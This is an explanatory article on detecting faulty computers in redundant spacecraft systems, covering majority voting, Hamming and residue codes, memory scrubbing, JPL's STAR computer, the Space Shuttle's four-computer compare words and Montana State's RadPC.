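# Detecting a faulty computer in a redundant autonomous system without recording every step

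## Watching a computer without recording every step

Fault detection in a redundant computer system means noticing that one of several computers has gone wrong while the others still work, soon enough for the machine they control to survive. Spacecraft, airliners, submarines and jet engines all depend on it. Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, trace the practice to the Apollo programme. The Saturn V rocket flew on a triply redundant IBM computer. The command module and the lunar module had no weight to spare, so each carried one main guidance computer, made reliable by simple circuits and strict quality control. Those single computers ran for over 100,000 hours in total with no permanent failure on record. As hardware became lighter and cheaper, carrying extra computers became an affordable alternative to perfecting one, but a craft with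 several computers also needs a way to tell which ones are faulty.

Suppose a probe is behind a planet, out of radio contact, with three computers on board. The computers are replicas that run the same program on the same inputs. Several times a second, each one works out how long a thruster should fire. At one step, two command 40 milliseconds and the third commands 296.

The two numbers differ by 256, which is a single binary digit. An energetic particle probably hit a memory cell in the third computer and changed one stored bit, which engineers call a single-event upset. The disturbance in the cell is the fault, the wrong number in memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the computer sends that number out as a command. These distinctions follow the standard vocabulary of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, who point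 out that many errors never become failures. For example, the program may overwrite the bad cell before reading it. Which term applies also depends on the system being described. The third computer has failed, but the probe has not, as long as something keeps the 296 from reaching the valve.

Because the particle did no lasting damage, this is a transient fault, and restarting the computer or rewriting the cell fixes it. But Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, warns that a transient fault can leave a permanent error if the design has no way to clear it.

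Something similar happened in October 2012 to Dragon, SpaceX's cargo capsule, though it was berthed at the International Space Station, where help was close. One of its three flight computers failed after a suspected radiation hit, Spaceflight Now reported. None of the three was hardened against radiation. A SpaceX director told Aviation Week, in *Dragon's "Radiation-Tolerant" Design*, that the company relied on a design that tolerates such hits because hardened parts are costly and hard to upgrade. According to AmericaSpace's *Despite October Mishap, SpaceX’s Computers Are a Go* (2012), Dragon's computers repair a hit to memory immediately, while a hit to the circuits that process information forces a reboot. The affected computer rebooted, but a rebooted computer is not automatically synchronised with the others. SpaceX offered to resynchronise it, but NASA thought that unnecessary, SpaceNews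 reported, and the capsule left the station on the remaining two.

How far a designer can trust any such arrangement depends on its coverage, the probability that the system detects a fault when one occurs. Lala and Harper consider a system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, built from computers that each fail about once in 10,000 hours. They divide one rate by the other and find that the system must miss fewer than one fault in 100,000. They regard proving such a figure by listing the likely faults and planning for each as tedious and extremely expensive.

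### Four ways to notice a fault

The most thorough check is to keep a full log of every computational step and replay the computation on another machine, which shows the first step at which the two runs differ. But a processor that completes 100 million instructions a second, and logs an eight-byte result for each, writes 800 megabytes every second. That is far too much for a deep-space radio link and a burden even on board. The check is also slow, because it cannot detect a fault until the second run reaches the faulty step. Lala and Harper note that an unstable fighter aircraft can veer out of control without a correct command every 40 to 100 milliseconds, and that some jet engines can blow up without one every 20 to 50. A probe coasting between planets has far more time, though not while its thruster is firing. Replay also cannot reveal a mistake in the program or a false sensor reading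 in the log, because both runs share them.

Checkpointing is related to replay but uses fewer resources. The computer saves only an occasional snapshot, or checkpoint, and restarts from it when a separate check detects a fault. Butler remarks that flight control systems have seldom used checkpointing because its overhead is too high.

A computer can instead test itself. Butler describes built-in test as running at power-up or whenever the processor has free time. It stores little more than a set of test problems with their right answers, and it sends only a pass or a fail. The result reflects the computer's state only at the last test, so a bit flip that appears and disappears between tests goes undetected, although the computer may already have sent a bad command. Butler gives 98% coverage as a common requirement, which allows a test to miss 2% of faults. That is 2,000 times the limit in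 Lala and Harper's example, which allows one missed fault in 100,000. Most built-in tests also raise some false alarms, so designers of safety-critical systems mostly use them to back up other checks.

The watchdog timer is an even smaller device of the same family. It is a countdown that a healthy program keeps resetting, and it forces a restart if it reaches zero. It catches a program that has stalled or jumped to the wrong place in memory, but not one that commands 296 milliseconds while still resetting the timer on time.

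Check bits reveal errors in stored data. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra bit added to each word so that the number of ones is even. If any single bit flips, the count becomes odd, and the circuit detects the error as soon as it reads the word. The Saturn V computer used parity bits in its memory, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design's account of redundancy. Two memories held the same contents, and the computer read and parity-checked both at once but used the output of only one. If the memory in use had a parity error, the computer immediately switched to the other and rewrote both from the good copy, which also corrected transient errors. Operation was interrupted only if both memories failed at the same location at the same time.

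Parity can't detect a wrong answer that is stored correctly. If the third computer's arithmetic circuit had produced 296 in the first place, the computer would have stored it with valid parity. Parity also misses two flipped bits in the same word because their effects cancel out, which is one reason many spacecraft use stronger error-correcting codes.

Comparing a computer's output with that of replicas catches bad arithmetic. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, quotes Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834, when computers were people, called it the surest check "to cause the same computations to be made by separate and independent computers". The comparison needs no stored history, because each replica sends its output once per cycle and a disagreement shows up in that same cycle. Replication requires extra hardware and coordination, and Lala and Harper report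 that a fault-tolerant computer can use as much as half its processing capacity to manage its own redundancy.

Part of that effort goes into making healthy replicas match. Their outputs are bit-for-bit identical only if they start in the same state, receive the same inputs in the same order, perform the same operations, and stay within a fixed time lag of one another. Some designers let replicas run more loosely and accept outputs that agree within a threshold. Lala and Harper report that setting these thresholds caused considerable trouble on the F-16 fighter, since a tight threshold raises false alarms and a wide one misses real faults.

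Comparing outputs can also be slow to catch an error, because the error may sit inside a computer for a long time before it affects any output. Smolens, Gold and colleagues (2004), in *Fingerprinting*, studied this problem in paired server processors. When they compared only the traffic leaving each chip, wrong values could stay in the processor's internal storage for so long that a trustworthy checkpoint required an interval of at least 10 to 25 million instructions. Comparing the full internal state would have exposed the errors but needed more bandwidth than chip packaging could supply. In their alternative, each processor condenses all its register and memory updates since the last checkpoint into a 16-bit hash, a short number computed from a long run of data, and the processors compare only the hashes. A hash has 65,536 possible values, so a corrupted history matches a correct one by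 chance about once in 65,536 times, which gives the paper's reported detection probability of 0.999985. A mismatch shows that the updates differed since the last checkpoint, but not which ones.

No comparison, of outputs or of hashes, catches a mistake that every replica makes.

### The arithmetic of two out of three

With three replicas the obvious rule is a majority vote: the craft takes the output that more than half of them produced. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what the vote gains. Let R be the probability that one computer works correctly for the whole mission. The trio gives the right output if all three work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two work. For the second case, two must work and one must fail, with probability R²(1 − R), and any of the three may be the one that fails. So the reliability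 of the trio is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.9 this comes to 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.8%. For R = 0.4 it comes to 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than the 0.4 of a single computer.

Voting improves reliability when R is above 0.5, makes no difference at 0.5 and reduces it below 0.5. The trio's reliability minus R equals R(1 − R)(2R − 1). The first two factors are positive whenever R lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of the difference depends only on 2R − 1. If each computer is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority of them is even more likely to be wrong.

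A computer that is reliable at launch can still reach R = 0.4, because R falls as a mission goes on. If faults arrive at a constant rate, R decays exponentially and drops below 0.5 after about 0.69 of the mean time to failure. After one full mean time to failure, a single computer has a reliability of 0.368 and a voting trio only 0.306. Triplication therefore suits short missions. According to the NASA account, the triplicated logic of the Saturn V computer has about twenty times the reliability of a single version over 250 hours, with about three and a half times the components, but the same scheme does worse than one unit on longer missions.

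Lyons and Vanderkulk avoided this problem by dividing the computer into many small modules, triplicating each one and voting after each, which keeps every module in the range where R is close to 1. With perfect voters, a computer that must run for one mean time to failure reaches a reliability of 0.95 when divided into 60 modules. With a voter reliability of 0.999, it needs 67 modules to reach 0.95, and its reliability peaks at 0.988 with about 1,000 modules. Beyond that, adding modules lowers reliability because the extra voters can also fail.

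The formula rests on three assumptions. One is that the computers fail independently, which is what justifies multiplying R by R. Separate power supplies, clocks and enclosures make this plausible for random hardware faults, but the assumption fails when a single cause disables all three computers (a common-mode failure). A mistake in the program they share can do this. If such a failure occurs on one mission in a hundred, the trio's reliability cannot exceed 0.99, however good the individual computers are.

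The inputs must also be identical. If three healthy computers sample a sensor at slightly different moments, an exact vote may mark one of them as faulty. The same can happen when a broken unit sends different values to different replicas (a Byzantine fault).

The voter can also fail. A single voter with a reliability of 0.999 lowers the system's reliability only from 0.972 to 0.971, but a fault in that voter can make the whole system fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicate the voters as well. The logic that manages the redundancy is arguably a bigger worry than the circuits. Butler notes that most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental version of the fighter, were design defects in that logic.

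### Detecting, identifying, masking and explaining

A vote among three computers performs several tasks at once, including detecting a fault and identifying the faulty unit, while other designs perform only some of them. Two replicas are enough to detect a fault, because differing outputs show that something is wrong. Identifying the faulty unit also requires either a third replica to make a majority or a self-test to break the tie. Even four computers may not be enough if two are faulty. In Butler's hypothetical example, four such computers split evenly on whether to release a parachute, and the voting logic has no sound basis for choosing.

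Masking keeps a wrong output from having any effect, and it can work without identifying the faulty unit. In some aircraft, each computer supplies a share of the force on a control surface, and the good computers overpower the bad one. The applications Lala and Harper discuss cannot pause for more than a few milliseconds, and masking lets them keep running without an immediate diagnosis.

Voting can also hide a failed computer. Once one of three computers has failed unnoticed, the vote is correct only if both remaining computers work. If each works with probability R = 0.9, the probability that both work is 0.81, lower than the 0.9 for a single computer. The Saturn V's designers therefore added disagreement detectors beside the voters. These circuits signalled the ground equipment whenever a voter's inputs differed, which mattered most in the checks before launch. They also narrowed the fault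 to one to three replaceable subassemblies.

Once the system has identified a faulty unit, it can use a simple counter to decide whether to restart or retire it. If the disagreement persists, the system treats the fault as permanent. Butler adds that even waiting a few minutes to decide does not degrade the reliability of a typical voting system.

Finding the cause of a fault usually does require a detailed record. In the probe, the gap of 256 points to one flipped bit, but it does not show whether a particle, a worn-out cell or a stray instruction flipped it. To find out, an engineer needs the history of that memory cell and of the program around it. A spacecraft can keep flying without that answer. Dragon had already left on two computers when NASA's station manager briefed an advisory committee in November 2012. His charts recorded that Flight Computer-B had "de-synched" from the others,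 but the radiation hit was still only "suspected", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX and NASA Still Determining Reasons for Falcon 9 Engine Failure*.

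## Codes that check memory and arithmetic: STAR, the Shuttle and RadPC

A majority vote can keep the probe's 296-millisecond command from reaching the thruster valve. Check bits can stop the same error sooner, in the memory where the particle struck, without a second computer. A single parity bit shows that a bit has flipped but not which one, so the computer needs a good copy from somewhere else. If a word carries several parity bits, each covering a different set of its positions, the pattern of failed checks locates the wrong bit and the computer can flip it back.

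Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published codes of this kind in 1950. His (7,4) code stores four data bits in a seven-bit word. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each of which makes the number of ones even within its own group:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

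Each position number can be made by adding up some of 1, 2 and 4, and the position belongs to the groups with those numbers. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so it belongs to groups 4 and 2.

For example, the data 1011 has check bits 0, 1 and 0, and the computer stores it as 0110011. If a particle flips position 6, the word becomes 0110001. Group 1 still holds two ones, but group 2 now holds three and group 4 holds one, so checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, so the computer flips position 6 back.

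This code cannot correct two flips in the same word. If positions 3 and 6 both change, checks 1 and 4 fail and point to position 5, which was correct. The computer flips that bit, leaving three wrong bits in a word that passes every check. The usual remedy is to add one more parity bit over the whole word. After a single flip, the overall count of ones is odd, and the group checks locate the error as before. After two flips, the overall count is even again, but at least one group check fails. No single flip produces that combination, so the computer reports an uncorrectable error and leaves the word alone. Three flips make the overall count odd, so the computer treats them as a single flip and miscorrects the word.

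This extended code corrects one wrong bit and detects two, and is commonly used in computer memory. Four data bits need four check bits, but the proportion of check bits falls as words get longer. Sixteen data bits need six check bits, and 64 need eight, for a word of 72 bits.

### Checking sums by their remainders

The parity of a sum cannot be determined from the parities of the numbers added, so a parity code that checks memory cannot also check an adder. For example, 1 and 2 are 01 and 10 in binary, and each contains a single 1, so they have the same parity. Adding 1 and 1 gives 10, which also contains a single 1, but adding 1 and 2 gives 11, which contains two.

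The remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their sum. Divided by 15, 23 leaves 8 and 19 leaves 4, so their sum should leave 8 + 4 = 12, and 42 does. If a faulty adder produces 43, the remainder is 13 and the check detects the error. If it produces 57, which is wrong by exactly 15, the remainder is still 12 and the check misses the error.

Only errors that are multiples of 15 escape the check. A single flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15, so the check catches every such error. It also catches a single wrong carry, which may alter many digits of the result but still changes its value by a power of two. Two flipped bits can escape if they are four places apart and change in opposite directions, because 16 − 1 = 15. A fault that scrambled the whole word at random would pass about one time in fifteen. Checksums for matrix multiplication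 work on the same principle, with the check going through the arithmetic along with the data.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a computer around this check. *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) describes a laboratory machine that began running in 1969, built with missions to the outer planets of ten years or more in mind. Voting trios do poorly on missions that long. According to the paper, early analyses had found that typical voting trios had less than twice the mean life of a single machine, while machines that replaced failed parts with spares had ten times or more. But the larger gain depended heavily on coverage, because a spare is useless if nothing detects the failure.

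Each 32-bit word in STAR held a 28-bit number and a four-bit check value, which was 15 minus the remainder from dividing the number by 15. This made every correct word a multiple of 15. For example, dividing 42 by 15 leaves a remainder of 12, so its check value is 3.

Choosing 15 kept the checking circuit small. STAR sent words between units four bits at a time, and each group of four bits is one base-16 digit. Because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, a word has the same remainder as the sum of its base-16 digits. For example, 42 has the base-16 digits 2 and 10, and adding the check value of 3 gives 15. A four-bit adder calculated this sum while the word was still crossing the data bus. The alternative was to duplicate the arithmetic processor and compare results.

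Remainders do not survive bit-by-bit logical operations such as AND. For those, STAR ran two logic processors side by side and compared their outputs.

Some faults leave the data intact but make a unit act at the wrong moment or not at all. A monitor, the test and repair processor, checked for these faults as well as for corrupted words. At each step of an instruction, it predicted which status signals the units should send and compared them with those that arrived. When a check failed, the monitor stopped the machine, reset every powered unit and restarted the program from its last rollback point, a checkpoint where the program had saved its registers in two separate memories. If the fault was transient, the second attempt succeeded.

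If the same unit failed again, the monitor treated the fault as permanent. It cut the unit's power, switched on a spare and returned to the rollback point again. The unpowered unit's data lines could stay connected because they put only zeros on the bus, which did not disturb the other units' signals. Replacing a memory took longer because software had to load the right contents into the new unit.

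Because all of this relied on the monitor being right, STAR ran three copies of it and took a majority vote, with two spares in reserve. If one copy disagreed, STAR reset it to match the other two, and replaced it with a spare if the reset failed. Because three copies had to run at all times, JPL's engineers put much of their effort into making the monitor as simple as possible.

### What the Shuttle's memories recorded

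Starting in 1991, NASA replaced the magnetic core memory in the Space Shuttle's general purpose computers with semiconductor chips, in which a particle can flip a bit far more easily. The new memory had its own codes, which worked inside each computer, at a lower level than the comparison between computers. IBM's *AP-101S General Purpose Computer With Shuttle Instruction Set* lists six error-correction bits for every 16 bits of data, the number that the extended Hamming code requires. Another three bits were copies of a single bit that protected the location against unwanted writing, and the computer took a majority vote among them. In total, the memory held 50 bits for every 32 bits of data.

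The correction circuits also produced scientific data, as the computers sent the ground the status of their memory upsets and the orbiter's position every few seconds. O'Neill and Badhwar (1994), in *Single Event Upsets for Space Shuttle Flights of New General Purpose Computer Memory Devices*, related some 1,400 upsets to altitude, geomagnetic latitude and solar conditions. Their predicted upset rates agreed well with the observed ones, provided that the thickness of the chips' sensitive layer was consistent with how the chips were made.

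This record held only corrections, so it could show where in orbit the particles struck but not what the program was doing at the time. Position was worth recording because upsets are not spread evenly around the Earth. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, keeps a map of computer upsets on selected Shuttle missions. The same archive lists a record from UoSAT-2, a University of Surrey satellite, whose memory upsets cluster around the South Atlantic Anomaly, the region where the inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground.

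The Shuttle's main engine controllers had no error correction. In *Shuttle Computer Problems*, a Usenet post from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, Waterman (1992) explained that staff read out the controllers' memory after landing to count the flipped bits. The general purpose computers had already corrected their own flipped bits in orbit and added them to a "soft error counter".

### Scrubbing

If the computer corrects errors only when it reads a word, a word that the program seldom reads can collect one upset and then a second that makes it uncorrectable. Scrubbing prevents most of these failures. The computer regularly reads every word, corrects any single error and writes the corrected word back.

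Suppose that a memory holds 2²⁰ words, or 1,048,576, of 72 bits each, and that each bit has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of flipping on any given day. The memory then suffers about 75 upsets a day. For two particular bits of one word to flip on the same day, the chance is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, so with one scrub a day the expected number of double errors is

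1,048,576 × 2,556 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.0027 per day,

or about one a year. With a scrub every hour, each bit has only 1/24 of the time in which to flip, and the chance for a pair falls by a factor of 24², or 576. There are 24 such intervals in a day, so the daily rate falls by a factor of 24, to about 0.00011, which is one double error in roughly 25 years. If the computer left the same memory alone for 30 days, it would find about 2.4 words with double errors at the end. An hourly scrub has to read only about 290 words a second, a light load for almost any processor.

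The calculation assumes that upsets occur independently, but a single particle can flip two neighbouring cells at once. If one upset in 10,000 did this within a single word, the memory would have about 0.0075 of these double errors a day, nearly three times the rate calculated for daily scrubbing. More frequent scrubbing would not reduce them. Designers can reduce the risk by placing the bits of one word far apart on a chip or on different chips.

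A detected double error still needs a response. On the Shuttle, it interrupted the program. The Aerospace Corporation's *Cause bit flip on memory via single event upsets* includes a model requirement that the spacecraft's own fault management handle such errors, and does not accept delayed monitoring by ground operators as a substitute. That seems the only sensible rule for a probe that is behind a planet and out of contact with Earth.

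### Errors outside the protected memory

The Shuttle's main memory had error correction and regular scrubbing, but the processor's local store, a small fast memory for registers and constants, had neither. *GPC PRACA History Relating to STS-135 Anomaly*, a compilation of NASA problem reports, gives speed, space and power as reasons. In flight, 296 of the store's 1,024 registers held constants. The computer loaded them only at power-up or on leaving sleep mode, so a constant with a flipped bit stayed wrong until the next reload.

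In December 1999, after Shuttle flight STS-103 landed, one of its computers failed to switch properly from run to standby. Engineers suspected an upset in the register holding a constant that the processor used to restart a timer, and simulating an upset there reproduced the symptoms exactly. A very similar failure followed the landing of STS-92 in October 2000, in a different computer and apparently from a different register. That computer had been running since before launch and updated the timer only when entering or leaving standby, so the error could have been present for most of the mission without affecting anything.

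The input/output processor had parity circuits for its local store, but the flight software ignored them. *GPC PRACA History Relating to STS-135 Anomaly* reports that, in tests, certain failures in equipment outside the computers could set off the parity alarm, possibly in several computers at once. The Shuttle programme chose to miss some parity errors in single computers rather than risk losing several healthy ones to one outside fault. This was probably the right choice, because an alarm that shuts down every replica at once turns a local fault into a common-mode failure.

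These checks left investigators little evidence when a computer failed on STS-135, the last Shuttle flight. In July 2011, general purpose computer 4 on Atlantis failed while the crew slept, and the astronauts sent its memory contents to the ground. *GPC 4 Failure on FD07 Dump Analysis Status* (2011) reports that the computer had tried to write to a protected location and that the write protection had stopped it. The computer had formed the address by adding an offset to a base address, but the base register contained only zeros, which cannot happen in normal operation. The analysts saw no sign of a software problem, but they doubted that they would find the root cause because the snapshot lacked the necessary history.

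NASASpaceflight's *STS-135* (2011) reports that teams were nevertheless confident that a single-event upset was the cause. SpaceRef's *Atlantis' General Purpose Computer 4 Healthy Again* (2011) mentions only an unknown hardware glitch. The computer's full recovery after a restart is consistent with an upset, but a single bit flip in the base register would have left all zeros only if the address had contained exactly one 1. If a particle was responsible, it may well have struck somewhere else. Mission Control could return the computer to service without establishing the cause.

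### Repairing a processor in flight

RadPC, a Montana State University computer the size of a Rubik's Cube, extends repair from stored data to the processor itself. It uses field-programmable gate arrays (*NASA to test rad-tolerant computing solution for space*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025), which are commercial chips whose circuits are defined by a configuration the user loads. Many of these chips hold the configuration in ordinary memory cells, so a particle can alter the circuit as well as the data passing through it. Reloading the configuration restores the circuit.

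Aerospace America describes RadPC as running four inexpensive processor cores redundantly. When radiation disrupts one core, RadPC takes it offline and restores its hardware and software to their original state. The other three keep running, which is enough for a majority vote even if one of them then goes wrong. STAR needed a spare unit for every replacement, but RadPC can reuse the same silicon unless the particle has done lasting damage. A separate housekeeping chip manages repairs, and NASA says the design also includes memory scrubbing and error-correcting codes.

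RadPC flew to the Moon on Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost lander, which launched on 15 January 2025 and landed on 2 March. According to Aerospace America, the computer ran consistently for eight weeks, six of them in transit. In eight days in the Van Allen radiation belts, it received as much radiation as it would have in eight years on the Earth's surface. It also kept running through X-rays from a solar eruption and, on the Moon, temperatures from −20 to 35 degrees Celsius. Brock LaMeres, the professor behind the project, said in late March that his team was "struggling to find anything wrong", though the analysis was not yet finished.

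The result is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much it shows about the repair mechanism. The article does not give the number of upsets in the cores or the number of repairs, and a computer that suffers few upsets will also run without interruption. RadPC also played no part in flying Blue Ghost. LaMeres told the magazine that he next wanted to give it a real task, such as analysing images for a lander to find rocks and craters.

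NASA's High-Performance Spaceflight Computing project takes the more traditional approach of hardening the chip against radiation, with fault tolerance built in. Microchip Technology makes the multicore processor in partnership with JPL, where tests began in February 2026. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026), published that May, reports that the processor was "working as designed" during radiation, thermal, shock and functional tests. The project aimed for up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers, and early indications are that the processor has 500 times the performance of the hardened chips in use. *Enabling Reliable, Fault-Tolerant Autonomous Lunar Habitats with High-Performance Spaceflight Computing* (Mikaelian, 2026), presented at a conference in March, proposes using the processor in lunar bases that must keep working for years without regular maintenance.

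The chip's extra speed could allow more checking, but JPL gave figures for performance, not for upset rate or coverage. Its tests had several months left to run, and NASA had not yet certified the chip for spaceflight.

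## The Space Shuttle: four computers compare sums of their commands

Unlike STAR's engineers, who could design a computer around its checks, the Space Shuttle's engineers had to start from one already on the market, because NASA wanted to avoid the cost of developing a new one. They chose IBM's AP-101, which was related to the computer in the F-15 fighter and had no triplicated circuits. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) described how IBM planned to make five of these machines safe enough to fly a crew. During launch, re-entry and landing, four would run the same program as replicas. The fifth would do less critical work, though on the Shuttle as flown it held separately written backup software.

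According to Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, the AP-101's self-tests could detect 95% of hardware failures. But NASA had learned to distrust built-in test equipment. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a NASA account of the Shuttle's electronics, explains that test circuits on earlier programmes had themselves failed and misled people about whether a unit worked. NASA preferred to compare the working data of several units doing the same job. This also suited ordinary computers, since the comparison uses data they send out anyway.

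The number of computers came from a rule that the Shuttle must be able to complete its mission after any one failure and land safely after any two. With three computers, two can outvote a faulty third, and adding a fourth allows for a second failure. Tomayko cites projections that computer failures would destroy a computer-controlled aircraft three times in a million flights with a triple system and four times in a billion with a quadruple system.

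In *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (Spector and Gifford, 1984), IBM's engineers describe two other arrangements they considered. One was to give each computer its own sensors and let it work independently. But if one computer calculated an altitude of 100.5 miles and another 99.5, the first might command the nose down and the second command it up, and the two commands would cancel out. The other was to put one computer in charge and keep the rest on standby. At the worst moments of a flight, the crew would have had only about 0.4 seconds to replace the computer in charge if it failed, so the switch had to be automatic. The engineers feared that a faulty computer might run the switching program by mistake and take command. They decided instead to have all four computers produce identical commands, bit for bit.

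### Giving four computers the same inputs

To produce matching commands, the four computers had to receive identical inputs and execute identical instructions. *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (Cox, 2007) describes how the Shuttle met both conditions.

Each computer was connected to 24 data buses, shared lines that each carried a million bits a second. Redundant sensors were on different buses. To read a sensor, one computer sent a request on that sensor's bus, and the others listened on the same bus for the reply. The requesting computer paused after its request to give the others time to get ready. With three motion sensors, for example, three computers could each request one reading, and all four computers would receive all three readings. They then applied the same rule to the readings, such as taking the middle value.

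A reading could still arrive garbled at one computer and intact at the others, so after each transfer the computers exchanged codes indicating success or an error. If any computer reported an error, they all discarded the reading. After a second error in a row, they had to decide where the fault lay. If two or more computers had reported the error, they stopped using the sensor or line concerned, but if only one had, the set dropped that computer.

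The computers also had to stay synchronized. The designers first thought the computers could run separately and compare answers from time to time, but small differences between their clocks soon put them out of step. Engineers at the Draper Laboratory, which had developed Apollo's guidance computer, suggested synchronizing the computers whenever they received or sent data. The design later added a synchronization point wherever a computer switched from one part of the program to another. At each point, a computer sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. For instance, 010 meant that a transfer had finished without error, and 011 meant that it had finished with an error.

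A computer that sent the wrong code or sent it late was removed from the set. Tomayko describes one such failure as enough, but the NASA reference pages that Johnson quotes in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* give the threshold as two in a row. Those pages also give a rate of about 440 cross-checks a second.

Healthy computers could still differ after they were synchronized. An urgent task could interrupt a slower one at a slightly different point in each machine. If one computer had just updated a number shared between the tasks and another had not, the urgent task would start from different values, and the two computers might then follow different paths through the program. The designers had expected 50 to 100 such shared numbers, but the finished software had thousands. Protecting all of them would have taken too much processor time, so IBM protected some and kept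 a written justification for leaving each of the others unprotected. IBM missed one design change in its analysis, and a computer dropped out of synchronization about 13 hours before the launch of STS-5, the fifth Shuttle flight.

### One comparison, step by step

Once the four computers had the same inputs and were synchronized, comparing their outputs was fairly simple. Each computer added up its critical commands for the cycle and sent only the total, called the compare word, because Sklaroff judged that exchanging every command would load the processors and buses too heavily.

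Suppose that one cycle produces four commands: 120, −35, 60 and 14. A healthy computer calculates

120 − 35 + 60 + 14 = 159.

In computer 3, a fault flips the bit worth 16 in the last command and turns 14 into 30. Its compare word is therefore 175 instead of 159. Each computer sends its word over a bus reserved for traffic between computers and stores the words from the others. After waiting long enough for all of them to arrive, it compares each one with its own, bit by bit. In binary, 159 is 10011111 and 175 is 10101111, so the words differ in two places.

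The computers don't vote after a single mismatch, so the Shuttle doesn't lose a computer to a momentary disturbance. If computer 3's word is wrong again in the next cycle, computers 1, 2 and 4 each set a bit in a register to vote against it. Dedicated wires carry these votes to computer 3 and to the crew's panel. Inside computer 3, a separate circuit counts the votes and sets a failure latch if it receives two or more. The latch turns on a warning for the crew and stays set until someone resets it.

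Computer 3 runs the same test and may vote against all three of its healthy neighbours. But each of them then has only one vote against it, too few to set its latch:

| Computer | Compare word | Votes against it after two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 1 |
| 2 | 159 | 1 |
| 3 | 175 | 3 |
| 4 | 159 | 1 |

Sklaroff left the comparison to software but gave the vote count to dedicated circuits. A computer that cannot compare words correctly probably cannot compute commands correctly either, in which case the others will vote against it. But a faulty computer may not pass on a message about its own failure, so the others need a way to force the warning. Each computer also ran a program to test the vote circuits, because a fault in them would not show up in the Shuttle's commands.

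A sum can also be right when its parts are wrong. If computer 3 adds 4 to the first command and subtracts 4 from the third, it calculates

124 − 35 + 56 + 14 = 159,

and its compare word matches the others. The same happens if it swaps two commands, for example by sending the rudder's number to an engine. An error that appears only in every other cycle escapes in a different way, because it never produces two mismatches in a row.

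Such coincidences should be rare when a fault scrambles the commands at random. Sklaroff estimated that the test used less than 0.2% of the processor's capacity and described its coverage as "nearly total". A second test caught computers that had stopped communicating by waiting a set time for each one to carry out its next data request. He claimed that the two tests together gave total coverage of the flight-critical functions. This was a judgement about the design, and he reported no experiment that injected faults and counted how many the tests caught.

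In Tomayko's description of the later system, the computers instead exchanged a 64-bit "sumword" 6.25 times a second, and three mismatches in a row counted as a failure. The word usually consisted of the lowest-order bits of the latest commands to the engines, rudder and other equipment. If it held those bits side by side, errors of +4 and −4 would no longer cancel, but an error confined to the higher-order bits would go undetected.

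Tomayko also reports that all the software for managing redundancy took about 5% or 6% of each processor, at least 25 times Sklaroff's figure for the comparison alone. The two figures come from different stages of the project, but the gap suggests that most of this processing went into keeping the computers comparable and little into comparing their answers.

### Why the comparison could be slow

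The computers exchange words 6.25 times a second, or once every 160 milliseconds. A fault that occurs just after one exchange causes its first mismatch 160 milliseconds later and its third after 480 milliseconds, which could be too late. According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a false command that drove a control surface to its limit could break up the Shuttle in as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight.

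The hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces prevented this by voting. Each actuator had four channels, each commanded by a different computer, and all four pushed on the same steel bar. If computer 3 commanded the rudder to swing fully left while the others commanded it to stay straight, their three channels overpowered the fourth. The faulty channel still reduced the actuator's force, but if the pressure difference stayed large for long enough, the actuator bypassed that channel and the other three regained full strength.

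Because of this masking, a faulty computer could keep sending wrong commands for many cycles without affecting the flight, and the comparison only had to identify it before another computer failed. Some equipment voted electrically instead. For example, igniting the boosters at lift-off required three matching commands, and separating them later required two.

The crew made most of the decisions that followed. A computer with its latch set could stop transmitting automatically, but only if the crew had enabled that function. Otherwise it continued to command its own channels until an astronaut shut it down. Each computer had an OUTPUT switch that controlled whether it could transmit on the flight-critical buses. According to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, a training text on the Shuttle's computers, a separate device read this switch, so cutting off a faulty computer's output did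 not depend on that computer. The crew could also give the faulty computer's buses to a healthy one, but the healthy computer would then control half of the channels instead of a quarter.

Fault detection was automatic, but Tomayko explains that shutdown was left to people because a mistake in the shared software could otherwise have switched off all the computers. The voting logic could contribute to this if the computers split two against two. If computers 1 and 2 agree with each other but not with 3 and 4, each computer can receive two votes from the opposite pair, enough to set all four latches. By 1984, IBM's team had never seen such a split, but the crew's procedures listed it as a reason to switch to the backup software.

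### What a full log would have required

Tomayko gives the AP-101's average speed as 480,000 instructions a second. If every instruction produced a 32-bit result, one computer would have had to send

480,000 × 32 = 15,360,000 bits per second

for the others to check all its work. A Shuttle bus carried a million bits a second, so this would have filled more than 15 buses for one computer and 61 for all four. The Shuttle had 24, and they all had other jobs. Tomayko's sumword needed only 64 × 6.25 = 400 bits a second from each computer, or one 38,400th as much.

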